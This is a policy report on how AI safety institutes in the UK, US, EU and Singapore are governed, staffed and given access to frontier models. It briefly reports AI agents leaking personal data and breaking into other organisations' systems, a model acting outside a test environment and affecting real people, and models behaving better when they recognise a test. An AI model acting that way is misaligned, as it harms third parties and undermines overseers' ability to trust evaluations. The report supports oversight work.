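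Parliament has no part in choosing the director and has had trouble arranging a meeting with the institute. In a September letter to de Zoete, the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that its request to meet the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The institute then offered a date when members would be away. The committee wanted evidence for an inquiry into AI and the workforce. This subject is some way from the institute's main work, which may explain the delay without excusing it.

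The American centre is more exposed to changes of political leadership. It belongs to an agency of the Commerce Department, whose secretary redirected it in 2025, and it had no permanent leader in November 2026. The European Commission appoints its own officials to manage the AI Office, so the companies that the Office supervises have no formal say in who runs it. However, the Office is not independent of the Commission's political leadership.

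A research agency or university normally appoints the head of a centre that it hosts. A minister who disliked the centre's findings would have to pressure the host's management or threaten its grant, which is slower and more visible than reassigning a civil servant. This arrangement protects the centre less if the host gets most of its money from the same ministry. In a network, each member keeps its own director, so a coordinator can ask members for work but cannot dismiss staff who do it badly.

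### Who sets the work programme

In the UK, ministers decide which risks the AI Security Institute should study, though scientists have much of the say over how to study them. The government narrowed the institute's remit to national security in 2025. UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025) reported that this removed its focus on bias, copyright and freedom of speech, and that the fact-checking charity Full Fact objected. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the institute's work "won't change", as quoted in TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*. Even if current projects continued unchanged, staff knew from the decision which new ones not to propose.

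The EU AI Office and the politicians above it have less freedom to choose its work, because the AI Act sets out its main duties. The office can decide which companies to examine first, but it cannot drop the supervision of general-purpose models to work on another subject. NIST's work on AI consists largely of voluntary guidance, which companies are unlikely to follow unless it is useful to them. This gives them informal influence over the American centre's programme, in addition to the administration's formal control.

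Japan's institute, one of those housed in research bodies, began with a modest programme of designing evaluations, studying possible standards and coordinating with other countries. A research body already has researchers with their own interests, and the institute may end up doing what they are good at. Singapore's institute, for example, grew out of a centre for research on digital trust, and one of its first three subjects was checking the origin of online content.

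It can be hard to tell whether a network has a programme. Araujo and colleagues found little government involvement in China's AI Safety Network and no website in Chinese. Its English-language website listed projects in 2024, but the researchers could not establish that the network had contributed to them. Its members might have done the same work anyway. France and India have given their networks clearer official backing, but these networks also add something only if their members do work together that they would not have done separately.

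### Pay and hiring in the UK

An institute that tests frontier models competes for staff with the companies that build them. Government pay is lower, and civil service recruitment is slow. According to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), the candidates the UK institute wanted were used to starting work about a week after applying.

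British law normally requires departments to appoint civil servants on merit after a fair and open competition. Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act allows the Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator, to exempt an appointment when the needs of the civil service justify it. Departments can approve many exemptions themselves. In a letter to heads of department, the Commission (2024) said they could do so for up to two years for posts below Pay Band 2 of the senior civil service (roughly director level), but had to ask the Commission to approve exemptions for more senior posts.

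The institute approached the Commission in 2024, and together they piloted "Class Approvals". The Commission approved a small number of posts in advance instead of judging each appointment separately, on conditions about the type of role and how the institute selected people. Candidates still had to pass several technical and behavioural interviews. The institute reported regularly on its hires, and the Commission allowed more exemptions as the institute showed that it was keeping to the conditions. The Commission has since extended the method to other organisations.

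These appointments filled some of the most important technical jobs. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists a Head of Testing appointed for 24 months in April 2025, and a Head of Alignment appointed a few days later. The Commission publishes appointees' names every six months, except where confidentiality prevents it.

Publication matters because hiring without open competition can let ministers or managers favour people they know. The Commission's 2024 letter mentioned interest in several recent appointments by exemption across the civil service, and the importance of public trust in them. Around the same time, DSIT, the institute's department, was answering questions about its own numbers. Its *Response* lists three such appointments in August 2024 and explains that many of its recent exemptions were used to hire short-term technical staff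 for the institute, with skills the civil service did not have.

The results look good. The institute has more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and DSIT reported in its 2025–26 accounts that the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. How much of this is due to the hiring rules is unclear, because the institute also offered money, computing power and a chance to examine models that few people outside the companies had seen. A body with the same rules but none of those attractions might have recruited far fewer people.

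An expert hired on a two-year temporary appointment may leave just as they have learned how government works, and exemption from open competition does not close the gap in pay. Nationality rules also limit the choice of candidates. The director's post was open to British, Irish and many Commonwealth and European nationals, but not to Americans as a group, although most of the leading developers are American.

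### Pay and hiring elsewhere

CFG compared how quickly three of the early bodies hired. Within 81 days of its founding, the British team had recruited people with a combined 50 years of technical experience at frontier companies. The American institute had appointed the researcher Paul Christiano as head of AI safety within 74 days. The EU AI Office still had neither a head for its safety unit nor a chief scientist more than 104 days after its launch. CFG concluded that the Office might do better to focus on enforcing the law and leave safety research to a new scientific institution.

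That comparison covers only the first few months, when the Office had to implement a law as well as recruit scientists. A regulator can also buy expertise it struggles to hire. The AI Office has contracted METR, an independent organisation that evaluates frontier models, to help with methods for assessing loss of control. The contract is one of five the Office put out to tender on different systemic risks. Contractors can start sooner than permanent officials, but the Office still needs enough experts of its own to judge their work.

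Research agencies and universities often have more freedom over contracts than ministries. They can take on visiting researchers, share staff with academic departments and let people publish under their own names, which appeals to scientists. Like ministries, they rarely match company salaries. A network avoids much of the recruitment problem because its members already employ the experts, but those experts have other duties and may give the network only a small part of their time.

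### Who may see secrets

Testing a frontier model can involve both the developer's commercial secrets, such as an unreleased model or the details of its safeguards, and the state's classified information, such as what its intelligence agencies know about a hostile group's attempts to build a weapon. An evaluator who can see both can design a more realistic test.

The UK put its institute inside a ministry partly for this advantage. The director must pass a security check and leads the institute's dealings with the national security community. A former GCHQ official could move into the job without leaving government. But the arrangement makes public scrutiny harder, because outsiders cannot check a finding that rests on evidence that is classified or that a company supplied in confidence. A parliamentary committee may learn little more.

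NIST's reputation depends on open methods that other laboratories can repeat, which fits poorly with classified work. The American centre had stopped publishing its research by November 2026, so it no longer benefited fully from NIST's tradition of openness.

The EU AI Office can require companies to hand over commercial information, whereas the British institute has to ask for it. CFG thought the Office's two roles might make it harder to win companies' trust, since developers have reason to be careful about what they volunteer to a body that can fine them. The Office has less need for classified material because the AI Act does not cover systems built only for military, defence or national security purposes.

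Universities are probably the hardest place to keep state secrets. They employ people from many countries and expect them to publish, so a university-based institute would need separate staff and rooms for classified work. This hardly matters for most research on safeguards. In a network, some members may have no staff with security clearances. Members that do can run the sensitive tests, but they may be unable to explain the results to their partners.

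### How wide the remit should be

Critics of the first institutes disagree about what is wrong with them. Some want a wider remit because AI affects people far more often through biased decisions, false information and changes at work than through biological weapons. Full Fact made this kind of objection in 2025. Araujo and colleagues noted a similar argument in India, where discussion in 2024 centred on what AI would mean for health, education and agriculture. They thought institutes concerned with AI's benefits as well as its dangers might appeal to more developing countries.

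They answered the first complaint by arguing for a division of labour. Agencies that already oversee hospitals and banks should handle AI's effects there, they argued, while frontier models change so fast that a government needs specialists who do little else. The count of 144 bodies gives this argument some support, since most governments already have ministries and sectoral regulators with an AI mandate. The division works only if those bodies do their part. When the UK institute dropped bias from its work, for example, another public body needed the skill and the duty to study it in general-purpose models.

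A wider remit would also increase the risk of duplication. In July 2025 a member of parliament asked how the UK institute differed from the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. In a reply reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute* (2025), the minister said that the AI Security Institute exists to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. That distinction is easy to defend while the remit is narrow, but it would be much harder to defend if the institute also studied AI in schools.

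Other critics think the institutes are too dependent on the companies. The UK institute cannot compel a developer to provide a model, so it has a reason to avoid offending one. Its defenders reply that it gets information through cooperation. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, telling parliament in March 2026 that close work with industry "enables information-sharing to mitigate risks" and that the institute had identified a large number of vulnerabilities in models. Some companies also told CFG that they had chosen to work with the UK institute because it did the best work. This evidence is anecdotal, and it supports the value of skill more than the value of a narrow mandate, although a narrow mandate probably makes it easier to become skilled.

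*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes how, in autumn 2026, the White House asked frontier companies to withhold new models from the UK's AI Security Institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days, but any trust it had earned from the companies had not protected it from a decision by their government. A month later, *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) asked whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew.

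Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that, besides running tests before release, the institute play a central role in a British assurance industry, made up of firms that check claims about AI systems through audits, tests and certification. The institute would keep developing Inspect, its free software for running evaluations, until companies and public bodies treated it as the standard tool, so that new assurance firms could start more cheaply. It would also help the government decide what to require of assurance firms, especially those checking AI in critical infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service, a separate body, could then certify the firms that met the requirements.

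The proposal would give the institute work that does not depend on foreign companies' goodwill. Hospitals and power companies will need someone to check the AI they buy even if a developer refuses to share its next model early. The proposal could also spread the institute's knowledge to people who use AI, whom the narrow remit barely covers.

The economic case is less certain. According to government figures cited by Cavanaugh and Camilleri, assurance already adds more than £1 billion a year to the British economy and could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. The higher figure would require very rapid growth and assumes that the government makes the right interventions.

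They accept that the plan would take the institute beyond its role as a security research body and would need a deliberate political decision. They also warn against overstretching its technical staff, and advise it not to become a research funder or lead the use of AI in public services. The institute already funds some research through its Alignment Project, which has awarded more than £27 million to over 60 teams, and its new host is responsible for leading the use of AI in public services.

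The institute would also face a conflict of interest, because it would be helping an industry to grow while advising on the standards that industry has to meet. Leaving certification to the UK Accreditation Service would reduce the conflict but not remove it, because firms that had built their business on Inspect would still have a strong interest in what the institute decided to measure.

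## Singapore: a university-based institute within a voluntary framework

Singapore already has much of what Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose for Britain. Its government publishes free testing software, explains to companies how to test their AI systems, and has begun to accredit private testing firms. Nearly all of this relies on voluntary guidance. The safety institute has no authority over companies, and no law requires the developer of a general-purpose model to have it tested.

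### Who does what

The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) sets AI policy. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) issues frameworks and runs testing schemes. IMDA is a statutory board, meaning a public agency with its own legal basis, and answers to MDDI. It is also responsible for growing the digital economy, so it both advises companies on the risks of AI and encourages them to adopt it.

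In May 2024, the government designated the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as Singapore's AI safety institute. The centre was then less than two years old and had a broader purpose than AI safety. IMDA and the National Research Foundation were funding it with S$50 million over five years, starting in October 2022, to work on "trust tech", meaning technologies that give people grounds to rely on a digital system. IMDA's *About Trust Technologies* gives as examples methods for sharing data while protecting privacy and for evaluating whether AI systems are trustworthy. The centre's tasks also included funding university research, helping companies turn it into products, and training 100 researchers.

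The plan therefore included AI evaluation from the start, but it predates ChatGPT, which was released two months after the funding began. The grant is due to end in autumn 2027. The next grant will probably be the first whose size the government sets with a safety institute in mind.

Although a university hosts the Singapore AI Safety Institute, the institute describes IMDA as its overall government agency. IMDA develops baseline policy, represents the institute in dealings with other governments, and shares the technical work with the Digital Trust Centre. Research can reach policymakers quickly because they help to run the programme. IMDA also provides part of the centre's funding, so a university host gives this institute less independence than it might give another.

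The Digital Trust Centre does its own research and coordinates research across the country. It lists six projects relevant to the institute: three at its own university, two at the government research agency A*STAR and one at the National University of Singapore. Their subjects include testing AI systems for unfairness and reducing hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

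The institute now focuses its own testing on AI agents and on how models behave in different languages and cultures. Singapore has four official languages, and a safeguard that works in English may fail in Malay or Tamil. The institute also studies emotional dependence on AI and "cognitive offloading", the habit of letting a machine do one's thinking.

### The guidance, from principles to tests

Singapore published its first Model AI Governance Framework, a general guide for organisations that use AI, in 2019 and revised it in 2020. In a parliamentary answer, MDDI (2025) said the framework aims to make AI systems explainable, transparent and fair, and to have organisations assign named people to oversee them.

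Outsiders cannot easily check whether a company follows voluntary AI principles. In 2022, IMDA and the Personal Data Protection Commission released AI Verify, a toolkit that companies can use to run technical tests on their own AI systems and show the results to others. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, now develops testing tools and standards with industry.

A separate framework for generative AI followed in 2024. It has nine dimensions, including security, third-party testing, the origin of AI-generated content, and incident reporting. Forbes, Brimble and Bin Zaid (2026), in *Using artificial intelligence to build a world-leading science and research ecosystem*, take its release as a sign that Singapore wants to shape global norms.

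In January 2026, IMDA launched its next framework, which dealt with AI agents, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Agents plan and act over several steps, for example by searching a database and then making a payment. In *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, Raji and Bashir (2026) wrote that they knew of no other formal framework dedicated to agentic AI. Their systematic search covered academic papers, so they could have missed another government's guidance.

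IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) separates two properties of an agent. Its action-space is the range of actions that its tools and permissions allow. Its autonomy is how far it decides for itself when and how to act. An agent that can only read a customer database has a small action-space, however freely it plans its searches. An agent that can issue refunds may do damage even if it follows a detailed script. IMDA's advice has four dimensions:

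1. Assess and bound the risks upfront. Before deploying an agent, a company considers what it could do, whether anyone could undo it, and how independently it will act. The company then restricts the agent's tools and access, and gives it an identity so that staff can trace its actions.
2. Make humans meaningfully accountable. The company divides responsibility among its own staff and its suppliers, and requires human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also audits the people who give approval, because they may come to trust the agent too readily.
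3. Implement technical controls and processes. Staff test whether the agent completes tasks accurately, obeys company policy and uses its tools properly. They introduce it gradually and keep monitoring it.
4. Enable end-user responsibility. Users learn what the agent can do, what data it can see and what they remain responsible for. Training helps employees keep the skills they need to supervise it.

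IMDA concedes that people cannot continuously watch every agent when a company has many, so its advice relies on checkpoints. The framework is intended for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them, and not for companies that train the underlying models. In May 2026, four months after the launch, IMDA added case studies of organisations applying the advice, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library*.

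The frameworks describe good practice, and IMDA's "starter kits" give companies a way to test for it. A kit for applications built on language models was released for consultation in 2025 and finalised in January 2026. The AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* covers four risks: hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure, and vulnerability to prompts an attacker has designed to mislead the model. The final kit covers five risks. A company connects its application to Moonshot, a free testing tool, enters an access key and chooses which tests to run.

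Singapore tests whole applications because a model's behaviour in a laboratory does not fully predict its behaviour in a hospital or a bank. The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* points out that people tolerate fewer errors from a clinical tool than from a customer service chatbot, and that connecting a model to an organisation's own data and software creates more places where something can fail. Application testing suits a country that buys most of its advanced models from abroad, but it is less suited to finding a dangerous ability that no ordinary product would use.

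### The laws beside the guidance

In July 2026, MDDI (2026) was asked what would make a high-risk use of AI warrant regulation, and answered that existing legislation addresses many of the risks. Employers who use AI will have to meet the fair-employment requirements of the Workplace Fairness Act. The police can use the Online Criminal Harms Act to disrupt scams that rely on AI. Parliament has also amended election law to stop the misuse of digitally manipulated content about candidates. In its 2025 answer, the ministry also cited the Personal Data Protection Act and the Broadcasting Act.

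These laws give the state real powers to act against harms and the people who cause them, but none requires developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before release.

Sectoral guidelines fall between the laws and IMDA's general advice. The health ministry has updated its AI guidelines for healthcare, and the Monetary Authority of Singapore, which supervises the banks, has issued guidelines on AI risk management. MDDI explained that a sectoral guideline may not require compliance at first, but gives the regulator useful feedback for future policy. Companies can therefore reasonably expect some of these guidelines to become mandatory.

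### How one test reaches a company

Singapore's work on AI agents that leak personal information without being attacked has involved every part of its AI governance system. In one such leak, in autumn 2026, Meta's Muse agent was trying to complete a sale on Facebook Marketplace when it gave a Canadian seller's home address to a buyer and arranged a visit without the seller's knowledge.

The Digital Trust Centre's research topics include automated red teaming, in which software searches for a model's weaknesses, and the use of one language model to attack another. The Singapore AI Safety Institute then worked with its Korean counterpart on tests for data leaks during routine tasks. The institute's *Evaluation Report on "Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains"* describes a joint exercise on agents that also covered leaks of sensitive information.

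On 14 October 2026 IMDA released its Starter Kit for Testing Agentic Systems for Safety and Reliability. The institute contributed to it, as did the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, a Singaporean scheme in which companies try out tests on real applications. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) reported that IMDA also consulted more than 20 companies that deploy or test AI, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Singtel. Public accounts don't link specific tests in the kit to specific research, so it is hard to judge how much the university's contribution mattered.

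AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) lists the kit's four steps: identify the risks, design tests, analyse the results and logs, then monitor and retest. Singapore's OCBC bank has described using agentic AI to take on new clients. A bank's agent might, for example, collect documents from business customers.

The bank's staff first identify what could go wrong, such as the agent sending one customer's accounts to another. They then create fictional customers and set the agent tasks that it could finish fastest by opening a file it does not need. Next they read the logs, because an agent might open the wrong file and still produce a perfect application, which a check of the output alone would miss. Finally, they monitor the agent in use and repeat the tests, for example after a supplier updates the underlying model.

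A bank that wants an outside assessment can hire an accredited tester. IMDA named the first five on the day it released the kit: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. The AI Verify Foundation accredits each firm for one year after evaluating its technical competence, track record and finances. Accreditation covers specific kinds of testing, so skill in adversarial testing of chatbots does not automatically qualify a firm to assess an agent that moves money.

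The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real-World Generative AI systems* (2025) reports on a pilot that paired AI users with testers. Participating companies wanted an accreditation framework, common standards on what to test, and more automation. The first accreditations came about 17 months later. The government's work has also influenced the university's. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* adapts IMDA's earlier kit into a process for other evaluators.

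Test findings normally go only to the company. The tester reports to the bank, which decides whether to change the agent. IMDA announced no requirement to send it the findings or to publish them, and companies are free to skip the test. If the agent did leak data, the data protection law could apply and the Monetary Authority could step in, but customers might already have been harmed by then.

### Agreements with Microsoft and Anthropic

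Testing with the starter kits requires access only to a company's own application. The institute needs a developer's help to study a frontier model more deeply, and in 2026 the government signed agreements with several developers.

IMDA and Microsoft signed a memorandum of understanding on 12 June. Malay Mail (2026) lists three areas of cooperation: technical research on AI safety and security, information sharing, and a policy framework for trusted access to frontier models. The research covers agents, new evaluation methods and safety in several languages, according to TechNode Global. The two sides may share their findings with other organisations where appropriate.

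The agreement does not promise access to frontier models. The Straits Times' *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (2026) reported that the parties would "explore ways to access" such models for testing. The agreement came amid concern about Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself. A framework agreed with Microsoft could not oblige Anthropic to share that model.

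Anthropic signed its own memorandum with MDDI on 14 October. It pledged to hold technical exchanges on evaluating its models for safety and security, and the agreement also covers training and the responsible adoption of AI. In *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*, Koh (2026) reported Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of policy for the region, as saying that Singapore does not get priority access to unreleased models. Organisations there can apply to the company's cyber-verification programme, like organisations anywhere else.

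Ministers had also been calling on frontier developers to share information about AI-related cyber incidents promptly. Sellitto said Anthropic was committed to doing so as quickly as it responsibly could, which leaves Anthropic to decide what counts as responsible.

The government has other interests in Anthropic. GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, first invested in the company in September 2025 and led a US$30 billion funding round in February 2026. More than 1,500 staff at GovTech, the agency that builds the government's digital services, use Anthropic's Claude Code to write and maintain software. These ties give the government more to lose from bad news about Anthropic or its products, though no evidence links either tie to any evaluation.

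Agreements with other developers focus more on adoption. MDDI's *OpenAI launches Applied AI Lab in Singapore* describes OpenAI's commitment of more than S$300 million for applied AI, talent and wider access to the technology. Google's partnership includes more safety work. According to Digital Watch's *Singapore and Google expand partnership on frontier AI deployment*, Singapore's agencies and Google are testing agents that operate a computer as a person would, and plan safety benchmarks for several languages and media.

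### Whether the guidance will become binding

Members of parliament have repeatedly asked what would lead the government to replace guidance with law. In February 2026, after Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot Grok, one member asked how the ministry would audit models for compliance with the governance framework. MDDI (2026) replied that testing standards were still developing. In May, Sylvia Lim asked what would trigger enforceable standards for agents in high-risk sectors. MDDI (2026) said it would keep monitoring how sectors used agents and adjust the framework as necessary, but did not name a trigger.

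The ministry came closest to stating a test for regulation in its July answer, which said the need depends on how a technology is deployed, what harm it may cause, and whether existing measures work. These considerations are sensible, but developers can't use them to predict when the government will act, which would be far easier with a cruder test such as a compute threshold.

Ministers sounded more urgent in the autumn, after a series of incidents in which companies' AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* (Lee, 2026) reports that Josephine Teo, the minister responsible for MDDI, suggested in September that AI may eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's. *Use AI to fight AI threats as part of Singapore's multi-layered approach* (Chee, 2026) reports that on 2 October she called developers' safeguards important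 but insufficient, because malicious users can download open models and run them independently. She also argued that testing provides the evidence for deciding what limits to set on AI systems, and promised further investment in the institute's capabilities.

Four days later, Teo said the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses of AI, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026). Because the study focuses on uses, any binding rules that result are more likely to apply to the companies that deploy AI than to the developers of the models.

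On 7 October another minister, Tan Kiat How, told parliament that existing guidelines and regulations already apply to agents. *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* (Tan, 2026) quotes him as adding that the government was reviewing how to "adapt and strengthen these frameworks and systems", the same words MDDI had used in its written answer of October 2025. In the intervening year, the government had published the agentic framework and the final starter kit for language-model applications, and had announced the accreditation scheme. All three were voluntary, and the review had not yet moved towards legal duties.

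By November the government was considering infrastructure as well as rules. The MP Tin Pei Ling proposed a registry where anyone could verify an agent's identity and permissions. AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) reports that the minister Jasmin Lau supported the aim but committed only to assessing whether Singapore might eventually need a national registry. GovTech is building an internal registry that records each agent a government agency uses and the officer responsible for it. The Monetary Authority is working with banks and AI companies on a system that would verify an agent's identity and authority before a transaction goes through. This could be more effective than guidance because an agent without the right authority could not make the payment.

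### Where the design is strong and where it is weak

Singapore's system works much better for companies that use AI than for companies that develop it. The table shows the five steps from a duty to an action in two cases.

| Step | A Singaporean bank deploys an agent | A foreign developer releases a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to have it checked | Guidelines from the bank's supervisor | None |
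| Access for outside testers | The bank can give access to its whole application | Only if the developer agrees |
| A suitable test | Starter kits, free software, accredited testers | The institute's own research and exercises with other institutes |
| A usable finding | A tester's report to the bank | Research results, with no set route to a decision on release |
| Power to act | The supervisor can intervene at the bank | No power over the release |

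Speed is the clearest advantage of Singapore's voluntary framework. Between January and October 2026, IMDA issued guidance on agents, expanded it with case studies and turned part of it into a testing method. But companies have no duty to report whether they follow the frameworks, so the government cannot easily tell how many do.

Using an existing research centre gave the institute a host, a budget and a network of scientists from the first day, but it did not remove the shortage of people. Forbes and colleagues describe an acute lack of AI talent and a continued reliance on foreign experts, despite years of training programmes. An institute in a university can recruit abroad, but it competes with the companies opening offices nearby for the same specialists.

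Singapore is also unusually good at bringing people together for a small state. Large American companies helped with the agent kit, and researchers from many countries produced the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities. A new taskforce of more than 20 experts from telecoms, media, cybersecurity and AI will publish advice on AI-enabled attacks in the first half of 2027. The risk is that companies help to write the tests for their own products, which they know best, but they have a reason to prefer tests they can pass.

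The most serious weakness is the lack of any duty on model developers. Defenders can point out that a small country has little leverage, since a developer that disliked a Singaporean testing law could stop offering its model there at modest cost. Koh reported that Singapore ranks second among 121 countries in its use of Claude relative to population, but that measures enthusiasm more than market size. Limited leverage helps explain why Singapore's ministers put so much effort into international rules. It is a weaker argument against asking developers for information, which would cost them far less than redesigning a model.

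The institute's lack of power follows from the same choice, and it would make little sense to let a university centre fine companies. IMDA or a sectoral regulator could hold that power and act on the institute's findings. IMDA already helps to run the institute, so Singapore would need less reorganisation than most countries to set this up. But it would need a law defining what IMDA may do in response to an alarming result about a model.

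Incident reporting would be easier to improve. Schwab and colleagues found that ten of the twenty jurisdictions they studied impose no duty of their own to report serious incidents, and Singapore is not among the ten. Its 2024 framework recommends reporting but does not define how serious an AI incident must be to report, so a company whose agent briefly opened the wrong database could honestly conclude that it had nothing to report.

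This also makes it less reassuring that, according to Teo, no government agency had received a report of an attack on its systems by an unsupervised agent. OpenAI's agent breached an Australian health database in June 2026, and the prime minister revealed it only in late September. A clear threshold would make an absence of reports more informative, though it would not uncover every hidden attack.

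### What other countries could copy

The testing materials are the easiest part for other governments to borrow. The kits are public and Moonshot is free, so adapting them to other languages would cost little. Accrediting testers for particular skills, and only for a year at a time, also seems sensible because testing methods date quickly. Any government could also follow GovTech and keep a register of its own AI agents and the officials responsible for them, since it can regulate itself without outside permission.

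Designating an existing centre as the safety institute is quick and cheap, but only where a suitable centre exists. Singapore had one that was already funded to evaluate AI. A country that designated a general computer science department instead might wait years for useful tests.

The voluntary framework is harder to transfer. Singapore has one ministry for digital policy, one board that writes the guidance and one financial supervisor, all in the same city. A federal country would have to coordinate many more bodies to achieve the same consistency. Companies also have reasons to take Singapore's guidance seriously, since a sectoral regulator may later make it compulsory and many want good relations with a government that invests heavily in AI.

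Singapore will chair the Association of Southeast Asian Nations in 2027 and plans to promote international standards and common tools for testing AI agents across the region, which will show how well its approach works in other countries. Its neighbours can download the tools immediately, but Forbes and colleagues note a wide gap in AI capabilities between Singapore and the rest of the association. Some members may need trained testers and better-resourced regulators before the tools are of much use.

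## How institutes get access to AI models

Singapore's agreement with Microsoft is only to explore ways of giving testers access to frontier models. Most institutes with better access also have it because a company agreed to provide it. Pre-deployment access, which allows an outside body to test a model before its release, can also come from a law that lets officials demand it, or from pressure under a law written for another purpose.

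### What access consists of

An institute's access may be little more than a customer account, or it may include a special version of the model and the developer's engineers to answer questions. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Testing an early checkpoint gives the institute more time, but the results may not hold for the released model because the developer keeps training it. Testing the final version avoids this problem but leaves less time to fix anything the tests find.

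Testers may get a model with or without its safeguards. Tests with safeguards show what an ordinary user could obtain, while tests without them show what the model could do for someone who had bypassed the safeguards or stolen the model. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had also left the test environment connected to the internet, and in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. Testers therefore need better containment when they work with a model without safeguards.

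Short testing periods limit what testers can find, partly because rare behaviour takes many runs to detect. If a model does something dangerous in one run in 100, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent runs is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That chance is about 35 percent with 43 runs and reaches 95 percent with roughly 300. Testers also need time to correct their own mistakes. A model may fail a task because the testing software gave it a broken tool, and someone has to notice this, fix the tool and run the test again.

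Information about training helps testers interpret a score, because a model trained on the test questions may look more capable than it is. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than it would in ordinary use. Testers can spot this more easily if the developer lets them read the model's reasoning. The developer's own test results save outsiders from repeating work and show them what to test more closely.

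The last part of access is the right to publish. METR, the evaluator that advises the EU AI Office, studied internal data at Anthropic in autumn 2026 to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR explained that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. That may well be true, but readers have to take METR's conclusion largely on trust. An MP raised the redactions with the prime minister in parliament at the end of November (Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

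### Access by agreement

Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that only legislation could give the UK's AI Security Institute a right to access models. Without it, the institute relies on agreements such as memoranda of understanding, which state the parties' intentions but are not normally enforceable in court. One of the newer agreements extends the institute's research with Google DeepMind.

Companies that give an institute access to their models also benefit. The institute's staff can find a flaw before criminals do, and they know things about hostile states and terrorist groups that a company's own testers may not. A developer can also tell customers and legislators that a government has examined its model. These benefits vary from one model to the next, and a company in a hurry may decide it can do without them.

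The American centre, CAISI, started in the same way, with agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI signed in 2024. It added Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, by which time Anthropic and OpenAI had renegotiated their terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The announcement came a day after reports that the administration was considering some form of pre-release clearance for new models. The timing fits the view of Araujo and colleagues that companies cooperate partly to avoid stronger rules, although the negotiations must have begun before the reports.

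An institute needs no agreement to access an open-weight model once it is public, since it can download the model like anyone else. This allowed the British institute to compare Chinese open-weight models with closed ones. But an institute that relies on downloads gets the model only after release, when the developer can no longer recall the copies. Testing before release therefore matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones, and an institute can arrange it only by asking the developer.

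Most governments do not legally require developers to have their models evaluated. Schwab and colleagues found such a requirement in only one jurisdiction in their sample, the EU.

### What private evaluators get

Private evaluators also depend on agreements, and have less bargaining power than governments. METR and Apollo Research, a firm known for testing whether models deceive their users, have reported test periods of days rather than weeks. A few days is enough to run existing tests but seldom enough to investigate a strange result, which usually requires building a new test and checking that the first result was not an accident.

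In some respects, a private evaluator can get more access than a public one. METR's work at Anthropic used internal data on how the company's staff and models do research, which no test of a finished model would reveal. Companies may find it easier to open their records to a small organisation that has no power over them and does not report to ministers. But it may need the company's permission for its next project, and it cannot threaten to ask parliament for a law if the company refuses.

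The UK government wants to narrow this gap. In the exchange that Byrne published, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed that independent experts check how developers manage risks, "potentially embedded within the AI labs". Embedded experts would see a model throughout its development, without waiting for a checkpoint. They would also work every day beside the people they were checking, so their terms of employment and their right to report problems outside the company would matter a great deal.

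### What the EU can demand

The EU AI Office has legal powers that neither the British nor the American institute has. Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act set them out in ascending order:

- **Article 91** allows the Commission to request the documentation that the Act requires a provider to keep, and any further information needed to check compliance.
- **Article 92** allows the Office to evaluate the model itself, either because the documents were not enough to judge compliance or because it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can ask for access through a programming interface or by other technical means, including access to source code. It can also appoint independent experts to do the work.
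- **Article 93** allows the Commission to require changes, and to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

A provider that refuses access for an evaluation risks a fine, as does one that ignores a request for information.

The Office began with Article 91, which it used to request information in August 2026. Companies must respond to such requests with documents and answers, but they can comply fully without giving officials access to the model. The documents may still be valuable, because a regulator that knows which tests a company ran and which it left out can ask much better questions when it evaluates the model.

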